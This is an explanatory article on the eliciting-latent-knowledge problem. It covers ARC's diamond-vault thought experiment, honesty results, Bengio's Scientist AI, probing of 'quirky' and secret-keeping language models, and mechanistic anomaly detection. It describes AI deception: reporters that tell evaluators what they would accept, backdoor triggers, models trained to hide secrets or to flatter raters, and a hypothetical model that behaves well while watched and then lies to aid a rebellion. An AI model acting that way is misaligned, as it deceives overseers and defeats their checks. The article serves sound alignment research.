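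None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail on a network anyone has trained. ARC works with worst cases because it fears that methods suited to present AI could stop working faster than anyone could replace them. ARC's best guess at a practical approach would still use many of these ideas.

### The 2022 prize and afterwards

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a contest inviting the public to submit better proposals. To win a prize, a proposal had to withstand the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC awarded 32 prizes in the main round, in early 2022, and later described new counterexamples for the main families of entries.

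One family of proposals builds on the idea that honest answers should change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a translator describes them in almost the same way, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise abrupt switches between cases that the predictor represents similarly. But the predictor might represent the world in sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the record while greatly changing what it describes. Honest answers would then often switch abruptly too.

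Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using its answers as a code. For example, people can't check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter could answer questions about it in whatever way gives the second AI the most information. Even without questions that obviously have nothing to do with the vault, the reporter could do the same with questions about whether someone has tampered with the camera, which people also can't check.

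In 2021 Christiano gave roughly even odds that a worst-case solution exists, but research then mostly changed direction. Christiano and Xu took up anomaly detection, and the Alignment Research Center also turned to "formalizing the presumption of independence", which means making precise the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise. It called this an open problem central to its approach. Other researchers have since formalised the elicitation problem, tried to avoid it by design, and tested partial methods on language models.

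### When every question is clear

Friedl and four co-authors state the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what affects what. Some variables represent an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so a good enough AI can infer it. The developers can't make the score depend directly on sunshine, because they never observe it.

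An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable, that is, if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where o is what the agent observes and the probabilities come from its own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a wrong call. He is still honest, because he reports his best guess.

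Correct feedback rewards honesty. If the referee is paid for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely. Friedl and co-authors also prove that, in suitable environments, the best guesses of an agent with enough information and ability are always right, so its answers are honest exactly when they are true.

Real evaluators are fallible, and they reward answers that match their own best guess. An agent can therefore get full marks by predicting that guess, and the paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator. This is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, then every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that gets the best possible score under any change of conditions, is an evaluation simulator. The ten fooled labels are a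 small example. Random mistakes need not have the same effect, because no agent can learn to predict them.

If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may produce either kind of agent, which is the impossibility result described earlier. For example, an engineer could label every piece of code in the training set correctly and still miss a fault that someone has hidden well in later code. The result applies to training that does not select between agents that do equally well, and ARC's penalties are attempts to make training more selective.

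The proof grants narrow elicitation nearly everything it could ask for. The agent and its developers share the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The evaluation simulator survives anyway. Limiting the AI to clear questions therefore can't secure honest answers by itself, and the first premise of the sufficiency argument needs separate support. (The formal set-up covers only the values of variables, so it leaves out questions about *why* a room looks as it does.)

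Its definition of honesty may also be too weak for the diamond's owner, because it doesn't require an agent to report its uncertainty. An agent that assigns a probability of 60% to sunshine and 20% each to rain and fog is honest if it answers that the sun is shining. By the same standard, a reporter that assigns a probability of 51% to the diamond being safe is honest if it answers that the diamond is safe, although someone choosing between plans would rather know the probability.

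### Bengio's disinterested predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, wants to build an AI that reports probabilities and has no stake in what people do with them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call it the Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The design starts with the training data. Most text records what somebody claimed, and the claim may be false. If a security firm's website states that a vault is secure, the sentence enters the data as "the firm's website stated that the vault is secure". The plain form, "the vault is secure", is for measurements, proofs, the results of running a program, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. Whenever the AI explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation, alongside others such as a wish to attract customers. This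 gives it practice at judging plain statements that nobody has labelled. After training, the owner asks her question in the plain form. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training about whether "the diamond is in the room", and this design tries to distinguish them by using a separate sentence for what people would say.

The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given some starting assumptions and all the data. Training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers once people use it, so the design excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. Before releasing an answer or approving an action, a separate "guardrail" uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a given harm, and blocks the answer or action if the risk is too far above the risk of giving no answer.

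Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would lead to the harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, counted before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated false reports of safety, or very large ones. Bengio's keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The argument for a small C is that training never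 gets a signal about which predictors are dangerous.

The talk's title is accurate, because the AI may still know things that it doesn't report. But Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust whatever it states with high confidence, and that this is enough for safety if they don't act when it is unsure. This fits the sufficiency argument well, since whoever chooses the plans is already supposed to treat "hard to say" much like "no". People might still have to give up most useful plans if the AI is unsure about them.

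The weak point is that the plain sentences may not mean what they say. For example, "the diamond is in the room" could come to mean "a person would conclude that the diamond is in the room". Both readings fit the data equally well wherever people conclude correctly. Asked after the talk which part might prove hard, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the AI's use of words with an ordinary language model's. Friedl and co-authors say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, such as the Scientist AI. Bengio therefore needs training to favour the honest reading. He and his colleagues expect it to, because a single fact can compactly explain what many different sources wrote, but they class this as an unproven premise that experiments must check.

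Bengio and colleagues list what a program for rewriting the data must achieve, but have not built a complete one. They also accept that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and say that the elicitation problem is "not fully resolved". The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, even though the owner could lose her diamond through such a mistake.

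### Experiments on language models

A language model's output can be wrong while its internal activity still carries the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models like this on purpose. They fine-tuned eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

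The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the right answer. For the main test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. Like ARC's reporters, a probe could have learned either which answer is correct or which answer the model is about to give, since the two look the same in training.

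A probe's score is how often it rates a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test switched from Alice to Bob without making the questions harder, the best method closed 89% of the gap. An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

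Probes on a network's middle layers tended to track the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. This is close to ARC's idea of discouraging reporters from relying on late variables, and it worked in these experiments. Training on more data did not always help. Contrast-consistent search, a probing method that needs almost no labels, closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

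Nearly all the questions were clear, since few people would dispute the answer to a sum or the location of a city. But the models did not know more than their judges. The researchers had every answer, and "hard" meant only the hardest quarter of each set. They explain that they couldn't use questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had no answers to check the probes against. So the result shows that honest generalization can happen when a model represents the truth in a simple way and its errors follow a rule that somebody taught it, but it leaves open whether this happens for a predictor that uses concepts people lack.

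Researchers have since tested models that withhold what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by inspecting its internals. Their larger follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two more kinds of secret. One model obeys an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt but won't reveal it. Another gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it.

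A second, smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The most effective techniques relied only on text the secret-keeping model produced. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Tools that read the model's internals also helped the auditor, but less.

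These secrets were clear, and the secret-keeping model knew more than the auditor. However, the researchers had planted the secrets and could check every guess. The models were also able to state their secrets, and training had only taught them not to. A human simulator poses a different problem, because it isn't hiding an answer that a well-chosen opening could draw out. Success with secret-keepers is therefore better evidence about lying than about ontology mismatch.

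Work from 2026 moves towards less artificial cases and training for honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that are already censored, so experimenters don't have to plant secrets. It applies lie detection to the original models and to versions with additional honesty training, including versions of Qwen3-32B. One test asks the model to classify an answer as true or false, and another invites it to confess. The questions are less clear-cut than sums because an evasive answer can be partly true. The study therefore gives each response an honesty score, and what counts as a lie depends on the chosen cut-off. The judges need to know the facts to give this score, so the set-up doesn't test a model that knows more than they do.

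*Split Personality Training* (2026) comes closer to ARC's picture of a reporter. It trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the model knows. Even for clear questions, that access doesn't resolve ARC's original worry. If the persona learns only from cases its trainers can check, it could learn to say what they would accept.

*MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a model that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and then amplifies them. It reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases in which the model's answer is wrong or evasive. Judging an answer wrong requires already having the right one, so on those questions too the judges knew at least as much as the model. The owner of a diamond would also need to know how often such a method finds "knowledge" that isn't there, because a false report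 that the diamond is safe is worse for her than an honest "don't know".

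## Checking only whether the usual explanation holds

A reporter has to translate whatever concepts the predictor uses into human ones. During 2022 ARC turned almost entirely to a narrower task that skips this translation. The method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for cases in which a reassuring prediction arises for a different reason than it did in cases people trust. The diamond's owner would learn only whether the usual explanation for a diamond on camera still holds, not where her diamond is. The same question about causes worked for the chair and the strawberry, but here a program answers it by examining the predictor's computation, without a reporter.

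### From trusted cases to a new plan

The method starts with a set of trusted cases, in which the footage shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. In each case, the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond that is consistent across camera angles and from one moment to the next. The next step is to find out why the predictor produces this pattern.

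One true explanation of the pattern is that people trained the predictor on real footage, but this doesn't help, because it would equally explain a correct forecast of what a rigged camera will show. ARC wants an explanation that derives the pattern from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the kind of input the network receives. For a simple predictor, the explanation might be that objects stay where they are and one of them is a diamond. For a predictor that models physics, it might be that a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light, which produces the picture.

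Now the planner proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera. The check tests whether the old explanation also accounts for this forecast. Suppose the plan lets a thief put a screen showing a picture of the vault in front of the camera. The footage looks the same, but light from the diamond no longer reaches the camera. The part of the computation that used to produce the forecast no longer does, and the check flags the plan.

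If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the check also fails. Light still travels from the pedestal to the camera, but the atoms on the pedestal have changed, and the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano thinks even an atom-for-atom replica would fail. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms, whereas here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to leave everything as it was. If a thief kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano would be inclined to define that as "not stealing the diamond".

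ARC is looking for unusual processing, which can happen on an input that looks routine, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in case x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new case x\*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary among the trusted cases, and how much comes from something new.

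### Which reasons to trust

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting that the camera will show a diamond. It may also assign a small probability to tampering even in the trusted cases, so a full explanation of its predictions would include tampering. Nobody will have labelled the parts of the explanation as good or bad. ARC proposes treating any reason that is rare enough as bad.

Suppose that, over the trusted cases, 90% of the predictor's forecasts of a visible diamond come from nobody trying to steal it, 9.99% from a locked door stopping a thief, and 0.01% from a rigged camera. The owner doesn't know which reason is which. She only believes that the bad ones together make up less than some small share ε, say 0.1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the total might then be the complete set of good ones. Only the full set and the set without the rigged camera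 qualify, because leaving out either of the other reasons would remove at least 9.99% of the total.

For a new plan, the procedure works out how much of the forecast each qualifying set explains and takes the lowest figure:

score(x\*) = the minimum, over all sets S that cover at least 1 − ε of the trusted effect, of the share of the effect on x\* that S explains.

If the plan works by locking the door, both sets fully explain the forecast, and the plan passes. If it works by rigging the camera, the set without the rigged camera explains none of it, so the score is zero.

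A legitimate reason that is rarer than ε also gets a score of zero. In ARC's extreme example, there are a billion equally common ways for an object to stay put and ε is one in a billion, so each of them looks as suspicious as tampering. ARC considers this manageable because one can choose a smaller ε or have the planner propose a mix of plans closer to the trusted ones. It's more important that the "reasons" are real components of the computation. If the procedure could sort cases into good and bad arbitrarily, it could make any plan look good or bad.

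### Heuristic explanations

All of this requires a definition of "explanation" that a computer can use. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove that a huge network's forecasts show the diamond staying in place. Running the network on many examples is easy, but it shows only that the pattern holds and can't distinguish between two mechanisms that agree on the trusted cases.

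ARC wants something in between, which it calls a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument. Mathematicians already use such arguments informally. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), but a heuristic argument suggests that there are. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. This chance falls as n grows, but slowly enough that the expected number of pairs grows without limit. Mathematicians assume the two events are unrelated until someone finds a connection, and can then revise the estimate to include it. One such connection is that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which raises the estimate.

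One can estimate a network's output similarly. Starting from some facts about the inputs, one estimates the averages and correlations of the numbers in the first layer, uses those to estimate the second layer's, and continues to the output. The final estimate combines many separate contributions, which is useful for anomaly detection because one can leave some out and see how much of the estimate the rest explain.

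No person has to understand the explanation. It could be as large as the network and written in a formal language, as long as a program can compare it with a new case. This is meant to get around ontology mismatch, since the predictor's forecasts have causes to explain even if it has no concept matching "diamond".

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given instance of a behaviour happens for the reason an explanation gives. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It had no simple account of why finding explanations should be feasible, and named that as the main technical risk.

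### False alarms

When the check flags a plan, the owner knows the usual explanation has failed, but not whether somebody has stolen the diamond or the camera has broken. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests either discarding flagged cases or investigating them. Someone following the sufficiency argument can discard them, as long as enough good plans remain.

ARC considers three ways for the diamond to look safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted cases contain no attempted thefts, a check for the usual explanation may flag a new and entirely honest defence just as it would flag tampering. In the comments on ARC's post, Vaniver said that in the typical important case, we want things to happen for unusual reasons. That seems right, because people would build a powerful planner largely to get defences they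 couldn't have thought of.

Christiano replies that the restriction is looser than it sounds, because the AI may protect the diamond by means nobody understands as long as the diamond still produces the camera's picture in the usual way. He also proposes using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate on the pedestal. On a quiet night, or after a clever defence, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief has to fake the two readings separately. To accept the defence but reject the tampering, one can ask why the camera and the plate agree, rather than why the camera shows a diamond, and look for the earliest point that the two readings' causal histories share.

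ARC illustrates the same idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In ARC's example, one sensor lights up at position (25, 25), and another lights up at (75, 75) exactly 200 steps later. In training this always happens because a single glider passes both sensors, but in a new case two separate gliders might hit them with the same timing. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to locate the glider inside a model by looking for the reason behind such correlations. The two-sensor proposal was mostly put on hold because it depends on what the explanations turn out to look like.

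ARC later considered using the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. Removing half the steps of an honest defence may let the thief take the diamond, but every camera will then show an empty pedestal. Removing half the steps of a plan to rig the cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks this is clever but sees gaps. An AI could pay people to do the tampering, and they would either finish the job or not start it. The method could also flag an honest AI for protecting the cameras against a thief who was trying to rig them, since half of that defence would leave half the cameras rigged. ARC had no solution to this last case when Matolcsi wrote.

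### Harm by the usual route

The check can also miss harm. In the simplest case, the harm happens outside the vault. If a plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal but burns down the house next door, the vault footage looks normal for the usual reason, so the check passes. To catch such harm, someone would have to collect trusted cases and find an explanation for every kind of safety that matters.

A harder case is an AI that behaves well only because people are watching. ARC describes a model that secretly aims to produce paperclips and predicts videos accurately during training in order to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Christiano hopes the check would catch the change, because the model's answers would now vary with its strategy rather than with its beliefs, as they did in training.

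Matolcsi doubts that this distinction is reliable. Such a model always does whatever will bring it more power in the long run, so in one sense it betrays people for the same reason it helped them before. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly would flag the betrayal along with many harmless surprises, while defining it broadly would miss the betrayal. The model may also have done small, unnoticed damage in the supposedly trusted cases, and then the explanation of normal behaviour would already include sabotage.

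### Experiments

Christiano thought existing models were good for testing anomaly detection, even though they provide no hard cases of the full elicitation problem. In one test he liked, researchers give a model a backdoor by training it to behave normally except when its input contains a hidden trigger. A detector that has seen only clean inputs must then recognise the triggered ones. Researchers can make this very difficult by having the defender choose a detection method before the attacker chooses how to hide the trigger.

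Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built benchmarks in 2023 that are closer to the vault. They made four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. A detector had to distinguish cases where the outcome had occurred from cases where it hadn't but all the measurements were positive. In one set, the measurements are tests of a short computer program, which can pass all of them and still be incorrect. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the sets but left plenty of room for improvement.

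EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested detectors on the "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and by an unreliable rule for Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector can't just look for mistakes, as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out. The team's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes new detectors built on attribution patching, a technique for estimating how much each internal component contributes to an output. None of them consistently beat simpler detectors that look only at the model's internal activations. The simpler detectors can flag that the model is in an unusual state, but they don't trace how that state leads to the answer.

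The team's detectors did very well on many tasks but not all. They did better when they judged a batch of cases together, which is less useful to an owner who has to decide about one plan. Standard techniques easily detected images altered to fool a classifier, but the team didn't test whether someone could fool the detectors themselves.

A broader study from 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on one environment and had them flag cases from another that differed substantially, using many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks, so the original quirky-model study's 0.95 is not a score to expect everywhere. The 2025 study's motivation was that a model can learn from influences its supervisors don't notice. For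 example, if flattery improves people's ratings, training will teach the model to flatter even if the raters don't know it affects them.

None of these detectors used the kind of heuristic explanation ARC wants, because nobody could produce one for a language model. Their failures therefore provide little evidence about whether ARC's method would work, but they do show that the easier substitutes are not reliable enough to protect a diamond.

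### Matolcsi's obstacles

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its plan. He then published three posts about the plan's difficulties, which ARC recommended to its readers. He thinks the false alarms would be frequent. Colleagues expected them only in outlandish situations, but he suspected that a thief with a slightly different drill might be enough to trigger one. He also admits that the disagreement may not be well defined yet, since nobody has an algorithm to argue about.

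Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) concentrates on finding the explanations. Given "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and a great deal of history, none of which is in the network. The network has only learned that one word tends to follow the other, so any explanation of its behaviour has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation could also include "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as one, which would hide what the explanation is supposed to reveal. ARC had itself listed such "empirical regularities" as an open problem.

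Matolcsi also worries that a search for the best explanation could waste effort on connections the model never made. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. The search might use its whole budget working out that gravity explains both, and never reach the part of the network that matters for deception. Ideally, the search would explain only what the model itself can explain, but he isn't sure this idea makes sense for a neural network.

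Other explanations rely on somebody's goals. A shopper expects food on the shelves because the shop employs competent people to put it there, and she doesn't need to know how they do it. Explanations of events in a world full of people and AI systems will often need steps like this. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will" applies equally well to an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that rigs the cameras.

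According to Matolcsi, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He gives it about 0%, but thinks the work may still produce useful techniques. In a reply under the post, an ARC member first hoped to postpone the problem of brute facts, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data.

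### ARC's work in 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, such as how much a chess-playing model's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. It would accept brute facts only about the data, and would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so there would be no reason to accept it as a brute fact under this method.

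This is a better answer to Matolcsi than ARC had in 2025, but it is still untested. The same researcher says ARC could test the answer fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. The researcher also accepts part of the worry about goals. If an AI builds another AI to do a job, nobody has a guarantee that the new one is trustworthy, and the first AI may be uncertain about it too.

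*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal overview from 2026, lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He thinks that if it did work, it would solve both deception and cheating on tasks.

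ARC now works mainly on using a network's weights to estimate what it will do. Its "matching sampling principle" is the claim that, for any type of network, some way of doing this is on average at least as good as running the network on random inputs. ARC's overview illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from 50%, treats the numbers as unrelated, and adjusts only for the 100 checked, so its estimate moves by less than one part in a hundred million. It doesn't extrapolate from examined cases to unexamined ones, which is the right kind of caution about a model that might behave well only while people are testing it.

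The researchers have such an estimator for simple networks with random weights, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve on it. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. ARC plans to record that structure as it forms, partly because cryptography suggests that in the worst case nobody could recover it from the finished network. Eventually it hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This safeguard would address how often a model fails, whereas the diamond's owner wanted to know whether one particular plan was a trick.

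Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he calls its approach the most promising single backup in case more conventional methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. ARC's approach depends on two claims. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that explanations would let people train a model on the causes of what it observes and not just on appearances, but ARC has spent little time on that recently because finding explanations is probably the bottleneck. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant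 chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

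## Choosing plans from clear answers alone

Suppose one of these methods works, and the diamond's owner can get an honest answer to any clear question about the consequences of her AI's plans. She still has to choose a plan. If a plan affects only the vault, she can ask whether the diamond stays there and whether anyone tampers with the cameras. But a powerful AI might also run companies or develop new technology, with effects that last for centuries. She would want to know how good those effects would be, but that isn't a clear question.

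Christiano and colleagues propose that a person judge only what happens close to her and leave the rest to people who will know more, starting with her own future self. They call this *indirect normativity*. The AI's goal depends on the judgments those people would reach, so nobody writes it down.

### One day at a time

The owner considers the people she might be in 24 hours, asks what happened to each of them during the day, and picks the one whose decisions she would most trust. That person becomes her delegate and picks the next delegate in the same way. After many repetitions, the latest delegate has learned enough to have opinions about the far future, and the AI takes the action that this delegate likes best.

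People will usually delegate to a near-future version of themselves, because they trust someone so similar. The owner might choose someone else if she were about to die or thought another person would decide more wisely, though Christiano and colleagues expect she would often want to think for longer first. She could even choose a machine. Christiano and colleagues describe the scheme for one person to keep it simple, but think it would work in almost the same way for a firm or a neighbourhood.

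In ARC's notation, M is the AI, and it is considering many possible worlds, one for each action it might take. H1 is the first delegate, H2 the second, and H-limit the last:

- H1 is the person, in any world M is considering, whom the owner most trusts.
- H2 is the person, in any of the same worlds, whom H1 most trusts.
- H3, H4 and later delegates follow in the same way, for a long time.
- M takes the action that H-limit would like best.

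### A locked door

ARC's example is whether the AI should lock a door. H1 is the owner tomorrow if it does, and H′1 is the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. Today's owner asks M about both. Suppose the answers are that neither is hurt, that both really are as they appear on camera, and that H1 has eaten but H′1 has missed a meal. She picks H1 based only on how much she likes what happened to each of them, without trying to work out how a locked door affects the world in the long run.

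M had to answer clear questions about who had eaten and who was hurt. "Which of these people should I trust?" is a question of value, but the owner answers it herself. Christiano and colleagues imagine helping her by having two AI systems debate which candidate she should choose. Each system would have to support its claims by asking M questions.

H1 makes the next choice, but so far she exists only in M's forecast, so nobody can ask her anything. M has to predict what she would ask about the candidates for the following day, answer those questions, and predict what she would say on hearing the answers. M does the same for H2 and everyone after her. Finally, M predicts what H-limit would think of locking the door tonight. She might favour locking it for a reason that has nothing to do with dinner, such as a burglar who would have taken papers that turned out to matter twenty years later.

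In the real world, an action can turn out in several ways. Suppose that if the owner locks the door, she certainly eats but has a 1% chance of being trapped in a fire, while if she leaves it open, she has a 5% chance of going hungry. If being trapped is a hundred times as bad as missing a meal, locking the door is on average as bad as missing one meal, and leaving it open is only a twentieth as bad, so she should leave it open. She therefore has to say how much she prefers one tomorrow to another, not just which she prefers. There will also be many possible versions of H1, who may disagree about H2, and somebody has to decide how to combine their views. Christiano and colleagues think people can solve this, but they don't say how.

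A delegate may also have no good options. If H5 has nothing to eat and the AI can't get her food that night, choosing between possible versions of H6 won't help. She wishes the AI had stocked the kitchen three days earlier. The AI should take that wish into account today, but giving later people a say over earlier choices makes the scheme much more complicated, partly because someone might manipulate those later people.

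Each step is a small comparison that the person making it can understand, so nobody has to judge a whole future at once. The scheme still relies on substantial assumptions about the world, the delegates and M.

### What has to be true

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that they consider critical:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
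- People can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Until then the AI takes care of the basics, as people now understand them, and this doesn't stop it from acquiring resources.
- The AI can reason about what people want, and about what future people will say, at least as well as ARC's report does.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation equally well.

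Keeping people safe might take far more of an AI's resources in a conflict than in peacetime. If food, shelter and protection take 1% of what the AI controls in peacetime, it has 99% left to compete with. But if a rival can release engineered diseases, the AI may have to put people in sealed shelters, which would take more of its resources and prevent people from living normal lives.

Waiting also has a downside, even if nobody is competing. If people's present moral views overlook some serious wrong, an AI that follows those views will let it continue while they deliberate. Most reasonable people could not follow the arguments in ARC's long, technical report without help.

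### Strategy stealing

ARC's assumptions that protecting people takes few resources and that people can wait without losing much amount to an idea Christiano had published two years earlier. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) examined when people could keep up with an AI that doesn't share their values. He first supposed that such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then expect 99% of the influence over the future. If they split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal players, and by symmetry each should expect a hundredth of the influence.

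This works only if each group can do as well as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous one that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money or energy. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

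An unaligned AI that wanted paperclips would probably begin by acquiring power stations, factories and computers, and make most of the paperclips later. An AI working for people could acquire the same things and hand them over once H-limit, or the real people she stands for, had decided what to do with them. The two plans would differ only at the end, so people would lose very little by taking their time to decide.

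Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the post's comments, complained that people used the phrase for two different claims. Sometimes they meant only that people could gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI. At other times they also meant that this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim could be false even if the weaker one were true, for instance if people must act quickly. ARC's scheme needs the stronger claim, since a delegate who takes fifty years to form an opinion would miss an opportunity that lasts only ten.

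Dai also thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something that researchers would have to make true. If that proved too hard, people might do better to seek a big enough lead to stop anyone from building unaligned AI, or to get governments to coordinate. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise to use in arguments, and agreed that the research goal would benefit from a better name.

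Dai and Christiano also disagreed about impatience. An unaligned AI may care only about the long run, while people also want to enjoy their lives now. Christiano had suggested that this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. Suppose people and the AI each start with half of all resources, and people spend half of theirs on the present. They then have a quarter of the original total to invest against the AI's half. That is a third of everything invested, and on the strategy-stealing assumption they keep about a third. Dai found this answer "too glib", because people who thought about it for longer might wish they had saved far more, and even through a one-time loss they could lose much of what the future could have been worth. Christiano largely accepted the worry and added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

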